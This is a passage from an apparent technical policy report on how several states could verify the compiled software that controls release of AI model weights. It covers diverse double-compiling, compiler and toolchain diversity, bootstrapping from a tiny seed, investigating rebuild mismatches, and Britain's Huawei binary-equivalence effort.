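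The last difference was in two unused bytes. TinyCC stores a certain type of ten-byte number in twelve bytes, and it never set the other two. After Wheeler worked around both faults in the source, stage2 and the compiler under test were identical.

GCC was also the compiler he had originally used to build TinyCC. Any attack GCC had inserted into TinyCC would have appeared on both sides of the comparison, so the trial showed that the method works in practice but did not show that TinyCC was clean.

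The second demonstration included a real attack. Wolfgang Goerigk had written two small Lisp compilers, one of them deliberately corrupt. Both compiled a factorial function into identical code, and both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. When Wheeler gave them a dummy login program, the corrupt one changed the message the program displayed. With GNU Clisp as the second compiler, stage2 was identical to the honest compiler and different from the corrupt one. A listing of the differences led directly to the login program. This was an easy case, since the compilers were tiny and Wheeler knew in advance which one was corrupt.

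Wheeler used GCC to test the method on a large compiler. He and his colleague Aaron Hatcher first tried to check the copy of GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux. They gave up because Fedora had not recorded everything needed to recreate it, even though an engineer from Red Hat, Fedora's sponsor, tried to help. Wheeler then built the C compiler from GCC 3.0.4 himself and used Intel's compiler as cT. He chose that old version partly because Intel's compiler gave errors when compiling newer ones.

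There were three obstacles. The finished compiler contained the name of the working folder, so both builds had to use a folder with the same name. The build instructions used an outdated form of the `tail` command, which current systems reject. The third obstacle took a long time to trace. GCC's documentation described a complete rebuild at each stage, but the build did not recompile a library called libiberty at the second stage, so the finished compiler contained code generated by two different compilers. Once he forced a rebuild of the library, stage2 was bit-for-bit identical to the compiler under test.

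Wheeler left the assembler, the linker, the standard C library and the operating system out of the GCC test, so the test could have missed an attack in any of them. The states should include the assembler, the linker and the libraries in their own test, because all of them affect the enforcement software's binary.

None of these trials revealed an unknown attack. Every unexpected difference came from a bug, a missing record or a faulty build process, so the states should expect their early trials to fail for similar reasons.

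### Later uses

On his web page, Wheeler says he knows of at least one real-world application since the dissertation, to GNU Mes, a small C compiler and interpreter from which the Guix system builds up its other software. The GNU Mes developers compiled it on Guix, Nix and Debian with three major versions of GCC, and later with TinyCC, and got an identical result each time. Wheeler considers this the first publicly acknowledged use of the test on a binary apart from his own. He adds that it increases confidence only to a limited extent, because three of the builds used versions of GCC and the systems shared many components, including the Linux kernel.

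He also lists two academic demonstrations. In 2018, Yrjan Skrimstad of the University of Oslo carried out a trusting-trust attack in the Go language and detected it with a version of the test that used three starting compilers. In a 2023 master's thesis at the Swedish university KTH, Niklas Rosencrantz staged an attack aimed at stealing Bitcoin and applied the test against it. He lists the newest entry, Laurent Huberdeau's *A Fully Reproducible C Toolchain Rooted on POSIX Shell* (January 2026), as related work, not as a use of the test.

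The public record thus consists of a few compilers and a few testers. These cases show that the method works on programs as large as GCC, but they provide no failure rate that the states could use to estimate how many false alarms to expect.

### What each state must do, and how often

The states can turn the test into a fixed routine.

1. Together, they agree on one compiler and list in the build specification its source, its parent's source, its commands and settings, and the hash of its binary. They do the same for the linker, the assembler and the libraries.
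2. Each state carries out the regeneration check with these inputs.
3. Each state chooses a second compiler, preferably one that no other state is using.
4. On an isolated machine, it runs the two compilations and compares stage2 with the listed hash.
5. It signs and logs the hashes of sP, sA, cT, stage1 and stage2.

A state has to run this test once for each new binary of the agreed compiler, before anyone builds the enforcement software with it. An update to the enforcement software needs no new test if the toolchain's hashes are unchanged. The states could therefore keep one compiler for years and replace it only when they need a fix or support for a new processor. A state that later obtains a less closely related second compiler can repeat the test on the old binary.

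Testing every release matters because an attack may be in the source only briefly. Suppose version 1 of the compiler is clean, version 2's source contains a self-copying attack, and the attacker deletes it before version 3. If version 2 compiles version 3, the attack can continue in version 3's binary. Reviewers who compare only the first and third sources will not see the attack. Wheeler calls this a "pop-up" attack and recommends testing each release before anyone uses it as a compiler. If that is impractical, he suggests testing at unpredictable times.

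The test can still miss the attack if version 2 counts as the parent. State B would then compile version 2's source with cT, and stage1 would contain the attack because that source openly includes it. Stage1 would pass the attack on to stage2, which would match the corrupted version 3. Reviewers must therefore read the parent's source as well as the compiler's own. The states could avoid this extra work by accepting only compilers that are their own parent, as in the example with invented hashes. State B would then build both stages from version 3's clean source and get a mismatch.

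States without the necessary engineers could rely on tests run by others. Wheeler suggests that trusted organisations could run the test and publish the hashes of compilers that pass. As with delegated rebuilds, if several states relied on one laboratory, they would have only one test between them.

### What the test does not detect

The comparison covers the file that the tester extracts, which may not be the one that runs. A corrupted operating system could present a clean copy of the compiler for inspection and run a different one. Wheeler's remedy is to shut the machine down and read the file directly from the disk. A tester can also treat the operating system as part of the compiler under test. This requires the operating system's source code and much more work, but leaves an attacker fewer places to hide malicious code.

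Neither measure covers the processor. If every state's machines contained chips with the same hidden alteration, the chips could affect both compilations in the same way. Wheeler thinks the method could in principle extend to hardware, but it would require a reliable way to compare chips.

The test also does not reveal malicious code that appears openly in the compiler's source. If sA contains an instruction to replace five signatures with four, an uncompromised second compiler will translate it faithfully, and stage2 will match. Wheeler's example is Microsoft's Visual Studio 2015 Update 2, which by default added calls to a data-collection function to the programs it compiled. The problem there was poor documentation, which the test would typically not have detected.

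Reviewers can overlook such code if the attacker disguises it. In 2003 someone tried to add a backdoor to Linux by writing "=" where a reader would expect "==", so that the program set a value instead of checking it. The developers noticed because their records showed a change that nobody had approved. Attackers can also exploit accidental bugs in the compiler. In 2015 Scott Bauer, Pascal Cuoq and John Regehr showed that harmless-looking source code could use such a bug to create a backdoor in sudo, a program that gives users administrator rights.

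The states therefore have to read the compiler's source as carefully as the enforcement software's, although it is likely to be far longer. This is a reason to choose a small compiler for a simple, standardised language, even if it produces slower code, since the enforcement software only checks a few signatures and speed hardly matters. A compiler written in a widely used language also gives each state more candidates for cT.

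## How different the national toolchains need to be

Diverse double-compiling gives a false match if the second compiler carries the same attack as the agreed one. Two compilers with different names may descend from the same code, so a state has to know the origin of its second compiler and of everything else the rebuild depends on, down to the processor. The seven states could not find seven unrelated versions of every part, but it is enough for each state to trust every part of at least one of its own builds.

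### What each layer protects against

The table divides a rebuild into layers. The division is a design choice, while most of the attacks appear in Wheeler's dissertation.

| Layer | Attack | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Hidden code that copies itself into new compilers and alters the enforcement software | A second compiler that shares no code with the first |
| Assembler, linker and libraries | Changes to the program after the compiler has finished | Tools of a different origin, and libraries compiled again from source |
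| Operating system | False copies of files, or changes to the binary as the machine saves it | A build on an unrelated operating system |
| Processor and firmware | Wrong results for one particular computation | A build on a processor of a different design |
| People and suppliers | One company or agency corrupts several of the layers above | Suppliers that no single government can compel |

The second layer is easy to overlook. GCC, for example, outputs text for a separate assembler, and Wheeler calls assemblers excellent places to hide an attack.

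Wheeler lists four ways to add diversity. The first is to use a second compiler with a different implementation. Ideally, the agreed compiler has never compiled any version of the second one, even at the start of its development, because it could have inserted code that recognises the agreed compiler's source. He thinks such an attack would be hard, since the attacker may not have heard of a new compiler at that stage.

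The second way is to use a compiler older than the one under test, because a program is unlikely to contain a trigger for another program that did not yet exist. The tester needs proof of the older compiler's age, such as the original disks or several copies that different people have kept. A newer compiler is weaker evidence about an older one, since its makers could have included triggers for many existing programs. If the seven states wrote a new compiler for the agreement, every existing compiler would be older than it, and an attacker would have to shape the new source code to set off an existing trigger.

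A third way is to change the operating system or processor. An emulator, a program that imitates another machine, provides part of this benefit. If the tester writes the emulator for the test, an attacker would have had to prepare for software that did not yet exist.

The fourth way is to alter the source code that the second compiler receives. State B could rename variables, reorder independent statements or translate the program into another language, so that hidden code no longer recognises it. The first compilation would produce a compiler that behaves the same way, and State B would give that compiler the original source for the second compilation, so the final comparison would still work. This takes little work and helps even when the second compiler is related to the first, but the tool that alters the source must be trustworthy.

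### Few compilers are unrelated

Most of the widely used compilers for C, C++ and Rust belong to the GCC or LLVM family. The table gives the origins of some compilers a state might consider, based on their makers' public information.

| Compiler | Languages | Origin | Limits as a second compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCC | C, C++ | GCC | Large; itself needs a C++ compiler |
| Clang | C, C++ | LLVM | Large; also in C++ |
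| Intel's current compiler | C, C++ | LLVM | Related to Clang |
| BiSheng, from Huawei | C, C++ | LLVM | Related to Clang |
| lcc, from the Russian firm MCST | C, C++ | MCST's code generator with an American front end | Made for MCST's Elbrus processors |
| Microsoft's compiler | C, C++ | Microsoft | Closed source |
| TinyCC | C | Its own | Few limits for simple C programs |
| CompCert | Most of C | Its own | Relies on another project's assembler and linker |
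| rustc, the standard Rust compiler | Rust | LLVM for code generation | Written in Rust |
| mrustc | Rust | Its own; translates Rust into C | Supports older Rust versions; skips many checks |

A domestic brand therefore does not guarantee that the code is domestic. Huawei also distributes a version of GCC. MCST's compiler uses the company's own code generator for its processors, but the front end, the part that reads the source, comes from Edison Design Group in the United States. Intel's older compiler, which Wheeler used to test GCC, had a front end from the same firm. Intel has since replaced that compiler with one based on LLVM, so a tester who repeated Wheeler's experiment with Intel's current compiler would be using a relative of Clang.

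C gives the states the most choice of compilers. For C++, the main options outside the GCC and LLVM families are Microsoft's compiler and those that use the Edison front end. Rust has one standard compiler, and mrustc is the main independent check on it. Because mrustc produces C, a state could combine it with any C compiler it trusts, but a Rust toolchain would still leave far less choice than a small C compiler written in C.

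The choice also shrinks as building the tools requires more languages. Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023) gives two examples. Building GCC has required a C++ compiler since version 4.8.0 (2013), and building the GNU C library has required Python since version 2.28 (2018).

### Separate teams make the same mistakes

If the available compilers are too closely related, each state could write its own. The teams would still work from the same language standard, and many of their engineers would have learned from the same textbooks. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether programs written by people working separately also fail independently.

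Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program.

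Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But some inputs made eight programs fail at once, and simultaneous failures were so common that the researchers rejected, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the assumption that the programs failed independently.

The objections came mainly from Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of running several versions of a program and voting on their outputs, and his former students. They blamed casual programming and inadequate testing. They also pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, that produced six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults removed before those versions were accepted, only one pair was identical.

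Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the relevant measure is how often programs fail together, which can happen even when their faults differ. They found no sign that the Los Angeles team had tested for independence. A NASA group that included one of Knight and Leveson's critics had tested for it with 20 programs from four universities and 921,000 inputs, using a method close to the one in Los Angeles. The group reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson, which is good evidence that poor working methods do not explain the result.

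Their reply also shows that voting helped. In the 1986 experiment, the average failure rate was 0.07 per cent for single programs and 0.004 per cent for voting groups of three. If the failures had been independent, the rate for the groups would have been about 0.00015 per cent, less than a twentieth of the measured rate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

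States that use AI coding tools may also get programs that fail on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On 429 of the million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

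Using different suppliers did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues compared 158 pairs of programs from different agent tools in which both programs failed at least once. In 87 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common error was in geometry, where many programs computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Voting in groups of three still cut the average from 387 failures per million to 131. The experiment covers only one specification, with one program per combination, so the exact figures may not carry over to compilers.

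It also measured only accidental errors. A corrupted coding tool could plant the same deliberate weakness in compilers that two states believe to be independent. Nobody is known to have tested this, but a state that writes its second compiler with an AI tool should treat the tool as one of its suppliers.

For diverse double-compiling, shared accidental errors matter less than these experiments might suggest, because the second compiler translates only one program. Wheeler adds that mature compilers pass large test suites, which usually include compiling themselves. A new national compiler would not have that record, so it would probably cause more false alarms and carry a slightly higher risk of shared errors.

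### Building a compiler up from 357 bytes

A state that trusts no existing compiler can start from a program small enough to check by hand. Guix reported in 2023 that more than 22,000 of its packages were built up from a program of 357 bytes. *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) had put Guix's starting binaries at about 250 MB and described checking them as next to impossible.

The small program hex0 reads pairs of hexadecimal digits and writes the byte each pair stands for. Its source is a list of 714 such digits with comments. Anyone who removes the comments and converts the digits gets the same 357-byte binary, which is why the Guix manual counts the binary as source code. An engineer can look up each instruction in the processor's handbook.

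1. hex0 builds hex1, which leads to hex2. These are slightly more convenient versions of the same tool.
2. They lead to a simple assembler and then to M2-Planet, a compiler for a small part of C.
3. M2-Planet compiles GNU Mes, which contains a Scheme interpreter in about 5,000 lines of simple C and a C compiler written in Scheme.
4. Mes compiles a patched version of TinyCC.
5. TinyCC leads to GCC 2.95.3, which leads to GCC 4.9.4 and the rest of the system.

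The states can all use the same seed, since each can check it without relying on the others. Each state would then use the compiler it builds from the seed as its second compiler in the double-compiling test. If the agreed compiler is a small one written in C, a state could stop at TinyCC and would not have to read GCC's source.

In 2023 the full sequence worked only for x86 processors, the type that Intel and AMD make. Nieuwenhuizen (2022) had listed a 526-byte seed for 64-bit ARM processors, but the later steps were not ready. GCC 2.95.3 does not support RISC-V, an open processor design, so developers had to add RISC-V support to a later version of GCC that C tools could still build.

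Interest has since spread beyond Guix. In *Please review the draft for January's report*, Nieuwenhuizen (2026) announced that a bachelor's student had adapted the method to NixOS, the operating system based on Nix, and that the work had landed there on 28 January. Levsen (2026) replied in the same thread that he looked forward to the same for Debian eventually.

The states would still have to trust more than the seed. In 2023 Guix ran its early builds with a 25 MB binary of Guile, an interpreter for the Scheme language, which is roughly 73,000 times the size of the seed. The Linux kernel underneath was also an unsolved problem, and the method does not check the processor or its firmware. The states would also have to read the source of every step they use, including the 31 patches to TinyCC.

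### A processor from each bloc

Both of the other routes check the software before it runs. The paired processors that Aarne and Petrie propose would check it while it runs, since the device locks if their outputs differ. If the states used paired processors for the enforcement software, each bloc could compile the program with its own tools for its own processor. A corrupt compiler or chip in one bloc could not release the weights unless the other bloc's processor produced the same wrong output.

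Safety engineers already run two different programs and switch to a safe state if they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe two programs on different microprocessors that controlled wing surfaces on the Airbus A310 and disconnected the system if their results differed by too much. The Swedish railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the lights turned red if the programs disagreed. An aircraft can switch to backup procedures and a train can wait. Keeping weights locked after a disagreement is also safe, but the states may urgently need them.

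Aarne and Petrie think the design suits two blocs best and that the extra cost might be tolerable, for example if security rose from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's cost. For the enclosure that both blocs have to trust, they suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc.

The states could reduce their reliance on the comparing mechanism by splitting the decryption key K into two parts. One processor would hold a random number K₁ and the other would hold K₂ = K ⊕ K₁, where ⊕ is bitwise addition without carrying. Either part alone reveals nothing about the key. Each processor would output its part only after counting five valid signatures, so the component that combines the parts could not approve a release on its own. That component would still need protection because it would contain the whole key after an approved release. Aarne and Petrie do not discuss this variation.

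The paired design also lets either bloc lock the device by making its processor disagree. This works like a veto for the weights, but a bloc could use it as a weapon when a country's economy depends on the computers. Aarne and Petrie raise a related worry that if one bloc makes the processors that control another bloc's chips, it could use deliberate flaws to restrict those chips. Shared mistakes also remain possible, as Knight and Leveson found, and two processors that make the same error would both approve a bad request.

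This design cannot replace rebuilds in the seven-state case, because each bloc contains several states that would still have to agree on what their bloc's processor runs. With rebuilds, a mismatch appears before the program is in use, and engineers can examine both files.

### One trusted path for each state

Requiring all seven states to use different tools would mean finding seven unrelated options for every layer. The goal is for each state to trust the tools it uses, and a state could still end up with a unique compiler that it does not trust.

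A weaker rule is enough for each state's own assurance. Let Tᵢ(ℓ) be the set of options that state i trusts in layer ℓ, such as the compilers whose origin it has checked. State i needs at least one build that uses an option from Tᵢ(ℓ) in every layer ℓ and has the same hash as the deployed binary. If the state's trust is justified, that build is a faithful translation of the source, and so is the identical deployed binary. This holds whatever tools the other states use, even if two states trust the same tool.

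All the states use the agreed compiler's binary, and some may distrust it, but the double-compiling test gives them a way to build without it. State B compiles the agreed compiler's source with its own second compiler, on its own processor. The result, stage1, runs on State B's processor but generates code for the controlled machines. Wheeler's proof allows the two compilations to run on different machines, so State B can use stage1 to check the agreed compiler. It can also compile the enforcement software with stage1. By the same reasoning as in the proof, the resulting binary should be identical to everyone else's if the agreed compiler is deterministic and portable for that input. State B also has to build the assembler, linker and libraries in this way to complete the build without running the agreed compiler's binary.

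A state needs to use all its trusted components in the same build. Suppose State B makes one build with a compiler it trusts on a processor it distrusts, and another with the reverse combination. If both match, an attacker could still have altered both, but only by controlling the distrusted processor in the first build and the distrusted compiler in the second. The two matches are useful evidence, but weaker than a match from one build that State B trusts throughout.

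A second complete path guards against misplaced trust. Suppose a build has four technical layers, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of compromise, and any compromised path produces the same bad binary. One path fails with a probability of 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent. Two entirely separate paths both fail 0.16 per cent of the time. If they share one layer, the figure is 1.09 per cent, almost all of it from the shared layer. Adding more paths that share that layer would not bring the risk below 1 per cent, as with the common-cause compromise of several rebuilders.

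The next table applies this to three blocs that have agreed on a new, small C compiler. The products are real, but the blocs' choices are invented.

| Layer | Bloc A | Bloc B | Bloc C | Separate origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second compiler | GCC | BiSheng (LLVM) | lcc | 3 |
| Assembler and linker | GNU | LLVM | GNU | 2 |
| Operating system kernel | Linux | Linux | Linux | 1 |
| Processor design | AMD | Loongson | Elbrus | 3 |
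| Engineers | Own staff | Own staff | Own staff | 3, unless they use the same AI tools |

The kernel is the weakest shared layer. Each bloc may have a Linux distribution it is satisfied with, but all three distributions start from largely the same source code. Code added there to detect the enforcement software could defeat all three build paths at once. Many people could read such code, though, so a hidden flaw is a more plausible danger. Wheeler warns that another program on the machine could exploit a kernel flaw to interfere with the build, so the build machine should run nothing else.

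The easiest improvement would be for one bloc, say Bloc B, to build on FreeBSD, an operating system whose kernel does not derive from Linux. The three blocs would then have two kernel origins. If Bloc B's build exposed a bad binary, the other two blocs would also be protected, because the states' rules bar the use of any binary with an unexplained mismatch. They would still depend on Bloc B's honesty, and would be safer with clean build paths of their own.

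The blocs should next switch to different assemblers and linkers, since Blocs A and C both use the GNU versions. They should also check who manufactures their processors, because the three designs may not come from three separate factories. TSMC in Taiwan has manufactured Elbrus processors and makes most of AMD's, so Blocs A and C could share a supplier that introduces the same hidden alteration into both, even though the designers are unrelated.

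## Finding the cause when a rebuild does not match

A mismatch shows only that two files differ, and the states then have to find out why. Open-source engineers trace such differences every week, and a British centre spent years doing so with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. No group of governments is known to have done this jointly, so the order of steps below is a proposal based on the engineers' methods.

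Suppose State A hosts the machines, State B's rebuild gives a different hash from the deployed binary, and State D reports a match. The build may have varied by accident, State B may have used the wrong inputs, an intruder may have corrupted State B's machine, someone may have tampered with the deployed binary, or State B may be lying.

### Securing the files and checking the basics

State B should save its binary, the inputs, the build log and an image of the machine's disk before it tries again, because a second build could overwrite the first. States A and D should do the same, and all three should enter the hashes of their files in the shared log so that nobody can swap a file unnoticed later.

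State B also needs the deployed binary, since a hash cannot show where two files differ. When State A hands over a copy, State B computes its hash and compares it with the attested one. If the hashes differ, State A has supplied a different file from the one its machines report, and it has to explain why before anything else. The states could save time by requiring the host to give everyone the binary as soon as the hashes are public.

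Next, the states confirm that they compared the same version by checking the commit hash, the hash of the build specification, the processor type and the name of the output file. They can easily make the mistake of comparing the program's own hash with the combined value in a chip's register, and the two will never match. If the states compared different things, the mismatch does not show whether anyone tampered with the software, and they repeat the comparison.

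They then compare input hashes, which the rebuild reports already list. If State B's hash for a file differs from the one in the specification, State B used the wrong input. If every hash agrees, the listed inputs did not cause the mismatch, but an unlisted tool or setting still could have. Agreement with State A's list is weaker evidence than agreement with State D's, because a dishonest host could list the agreed source code and compile something else.

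### Repeating the build and exchanging parts

State B now builds the program at least twice more and compares all its hashes. If they differ, the cause is a chance effect in the build or a faulty machine. If every build gives the same unexpected hash, that rules out a one-off fault but not a rare effect. If an effect appears in one build out of 20, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it would appear in neither of two further builds.

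If one of the repeat builds matches the deployed binary, that removes most of the suspicion, however many earlier attempts failed, because an honest machine would hardly ever produce an attacker's altered file by accident. The states should still find and remove the source of randomness in the build. A dishonest programmer could have put it into the build script on purpose, so that the host could run the build many times and pick the result it liked.

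If the mismatch persists, States B and D swap input folders. State D's machine builds from State B's complete folder, including any stray files that the lists omit, and State B's machine builds from State D's folder. The table shows how to interpret the results.

| State B's inputs on State D's machine | State D's inputs on State B's machine | Where the difference lies |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Mismatch | Between the machines |
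| Mismatch | Match | Between the inputs |
| Mismatch | Mismatch | In both, so there are at least two causes |
| Match | Match | In neither alone, which suggests a chance effect or an operator's error |

The engineers can narrow down the cause further by repeatedly halving the list of differences between the two machines. If the machines differ in 64 respects, such as installed packages and settings, the engineers change 32 of them on State B's machine to match State D's and build again. The result shows which half contains the cause. Repeating this finds the cause in six builds, provided there is only one.

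The exchange shows where the difference arises but not which side is right. State D's machine may match because it carries the same corrupt firmware as the host's. The states therefore need a third machine, from a supplier that neither State A nor State D uses. If that machine produces State B's hash, suspicion shifts to the machines that matched.

Governments will be reluctant to let rivals handle their computers, so a build machine should hold no secrets. If both states own the same model of computer, they can exchange disk images instead of hardware.

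### Comparing the binaries piece by piece

The remaining steps examine the contents of the two files, usually with diffoscope, a free program that the Reproducible Builds project maintains. It unpacks both files and every archive nested inside them. It then converts each part to readable text where it can, for example by translating machine code into named instructions, and lists the lines that differ. For formats it cannot convert, it shows the raw bytes.

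State B should run diffoscope on an isolated machine because the files it opens may be hostile. State B also has reason to check important differences with a second, unrelated tool, since a tool can itself be altered, as Thompson's disassembler was.

Suppose first that diffoscope finds different text in an error message:

```
State B     /build/b/gate/count.c: too few signatures
Deployed    /srv/host/gate/count.c: too few signatures
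```

This is the build-path problem, which the acceptance test should have caught. The host's folder name is one character longer, so text stored after it may move, and every instruction that refers to the moved text then contains a different address. The mismatch is harmless but can look alarming, because one folder name can produce hundreds of differing lines.

Now suppose that diffoscope finds a single difference, in the code that counts signatures. On an ordinary PC processor it might look like this, with the bytes on the left and the instructions on the right:

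```
State B     83 f8 04    cmp  $0x4,%eax
            7e 0a       jle  refuse

Deployed    83 f8 04    cmp  $0x4,%eax
            7c 0a       jl   refuse
```

Both versions compare the number of valid signatures with four. State B's binary refuses the request if there are four or fewer, so releasing the weights takes five signatures. The deployed binary refuses only if there are fewer than four, so four signatures are enough. The bytes that encode these two conditions, 7e and 7c, differ in one bit.

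A faulty memory chip can also flip a bit, but a 100-kilobyte program contains 800,000 bits, so a random fault would hit this particular bit about once in 800,000 times. A random fault on the host's machine would not explain State D's match either.

The last step is to trace each difference to the tool that wrote it and the line of source code it came from, then correct the suspected cause and rebuild. State B could repeat its build using the host's folder name. If the new hash equals the deployed one, the folder name explains the entire mismatch. If not, another difference remains, and State B runs diffoscope again on the new pair of files. Without this test, an attacker could hide the altered jump among the hundreds of lines that the folder name had changed.

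Reproducible Builds (2017) reports that in one week of November that year, contributors added 73 reviews of unreproducible packages, updated 88 and removed 40. The project names recurring causes, such as a build path captured in assembly objects, so that others can recognise them. The seven states could keep a similar catalogue for their own program.

### What the investigation can find

Each of the possible explanations has typical signs, and most have a test that can confirm them.

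| Finding | Typical signs | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental variation | One state's builds disagree with each other, or the difference is a date, a path or the order of items | Removing the cause gives the deployed hash |
| Wrong inputs | An input's hash differs from the specification, or several states fail in the same way | The correct input gives the deployed hash |
| Corrupted rebuilder | One machine always gives the same odd result, while unrelated machines match | A clean machine in the same state matches |
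| Tampered deployed binary | Unrelated machines agree with one another but not with the host, and no line of source code accounts for the difference | The host cannot recreate its binary from the agreed inputs on a clean machine, with witnesses present |
| False report | The state cannot produce its binary or log, or nobody can repeat its result | A build in front of witnesses gives the deployed hash |

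A corrupted rebuilder and a false report are hard to tell apart. A dishonest State B could change one byte of a matching binary, present the result as its own build and later blame a broken machine. A build in front of witnesses would settle the most important question, whether the deployed binary is sound, even if nobody could prove that State B had lied.

With proof of tampering, engineers would still have to find out who did it. State A's government may have altered the binary, or an intruder may have altered it on the state's build server, as happened to SolarWinds. To tell which, engineers would need the server's logs and disk image, which State A holds. They would also have to investigate State D, because a match with a tampered binary means that State D copied the hash, shares a corrupted tool with the host or is working with the host.

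### How suspicious a mismatch is

Before any of this work, State B can estimate how worried it should be. Let t be the probability that someone has tampered with a release and q the probability that an honest rebuild of a clean release fails to match for an innocent reason. Then

P(tampering, given a mismatch) = t / (t + (1 − t) q).

Suppose 1 in 1,000 releases is tampered with, and every tampered release causes a mismatch. Among 100,000 releases, tampering then causes 100 mismatches. If innocent failures affect 5 per cent of the 99,900 clean releases, they cause another 4,995 mismatches, and tampering accounts for 100 out of 5,095, or about 2 per cent. If innocent failures affect only 0.05 per cent, they cause about 50 mismatches, and tampering accounts for 100 out of 150, or about 67 per cent.

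| Innocent failures | Tampering in 1 release in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 17% | 2% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 67% | 17% |

If innocent failures are as common as tampering, a mismatch is about equally likely to come from either. Innocent failure rates this low are realistic for a well-prepared build. Andrew Ayer's Go rebuilds suggest an upper limit of 0.11 per cent. At that rate, if someone had tampered with 1 release in 1,000, 48 per cent of mismatches would be due to tampering.

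The calculation uses a tampering rate of 1 in 1,000 only as an illustration, because nobody has measured how often governments would tamper with shared enforcement software. The formula also assumes that tampering always causes a mismatch, which is false if State B's tools add the same alteration as the host's. It treats tampering and innocent failures as unrelated, although a host that wanted to cheat might wait for a release with an unstable build, when one more mismatch would attract little attention.

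Finally, the formula applies only if State B is honest. If State B falsely reports a mismatch for 1 per cent of clean releases, the chance that a reported mismatch means tampering drops from 67 to about 9 per cent, even with innocent failures at 0.05 per cent. Other governments will therefore be less alarmed by State B's report than State B is, until they repeat the build themselves.

Each step of the investigation that fails to explain a mismatch raises the estimated probability that tampering caused it. In the example with 5 per cent innocent failures, suppose that comparing versions and inputs explains four out of five of them. About 1,000 innocent mismatches remain alongside the 100 from tampering, so tampering accounts for 9 per cent of the unexplained mismatches. If repeated builds and exchanges then explain nine-tenths of the remaining innocent mismatches, that share rises to 50 per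 cent.

Given the harm a leak could do, even a 2 per cent chance deserves a full investigation, but it would be a poor basis for a public accusation.

### Britain's attempt to match Huawei's binaries

In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the British government. Its staff examined the source code of Huawei equipment used in British telephone and broadband networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, led on technical matters for the government. From 2014 an Oversight Board reported on the centre each year to the National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair.

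The centre's findings applied to British networks only if the source code in Banbury produced the binaries running on those networks. The board's term for demonstrating this was "binary equivalence". The centre first tried to do so in 2011 and failed, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei's headquarters team had been sending only the part of the source code that covered the features British operators had bought. In the table above, this counts as having the wrong inputs.

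Official confidence was still high in 2016 and 2017. In its 2016 report the HCSEC Oversight Board described binary equivalence as very challenging because Huawei's build process was so complex, but thought the early work showed promise. That year the centre also reported many of the faults in the build process, and Huawei rejected the findings. In December 2016 the company promised to supply all the code and build environments and to achieve equivalence for every product. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any national security risks were "sufficiently mitigated".

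A year later the board withdrew that assurance. Huawei had redelivered the source code for all the products three months early, and every new package contained more code than before. But an analysis of four products from different product groups found that none of the build processes was repeatable. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) records that, after considerable work on all sides, one of the four could be built repeatedly from source to the released version. The board expected repeatable builds for the other three and a second batch in the first half of 2018, and for all remaining products by mid-2020. Until then it could offer only "limited assurance", since nobody could trace the code the centre had examined to the programs the operators ran. The board was also cautious because third-party software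 in Huawei's products would lose long-term support in 2020.

The dates slipped, and by the end of 2018 the centre had not finished checking the binaries Huawei had delivered for the other three products. It had postponed work on one of them until 2019. The only success, a broadband product, was of no practical use because it depended on software versions that no British operator could accommodate. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives these results and explains why the builds would not match.

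When a build started, many of the virtual machines on which Huawei compiled its software still contained source code and other remnants of earlier builds. Engineers had installed some tools several times, or in places where nobody needed them. Many tools were long out of support, and some gave different results from run to run or optimised the program differently depending on an environment variable. Huawei's teams also managed the source code inconsistently. Products contained several copies and versions of the same component, and components with the same version number differed significantly. Some components went back to an older version when the product moved to a newer one.

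The centre and the NCSC concluded that repairing one product at a time was a poor use of effort and that Huawei should redesign its build process from scratch. Huawei said it would spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The board welcomed the money but regarded it as a proposed budget for unspecified activities. The NCSC had also rejected Huawei's repair plan for one major product, a 4G base station. Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* (2019) pointed to an open letter in which the company's founder, Ren Zhengfei, had explained the programme to all employees. It also noted that the level of assurance was essentially the same as in 2018.

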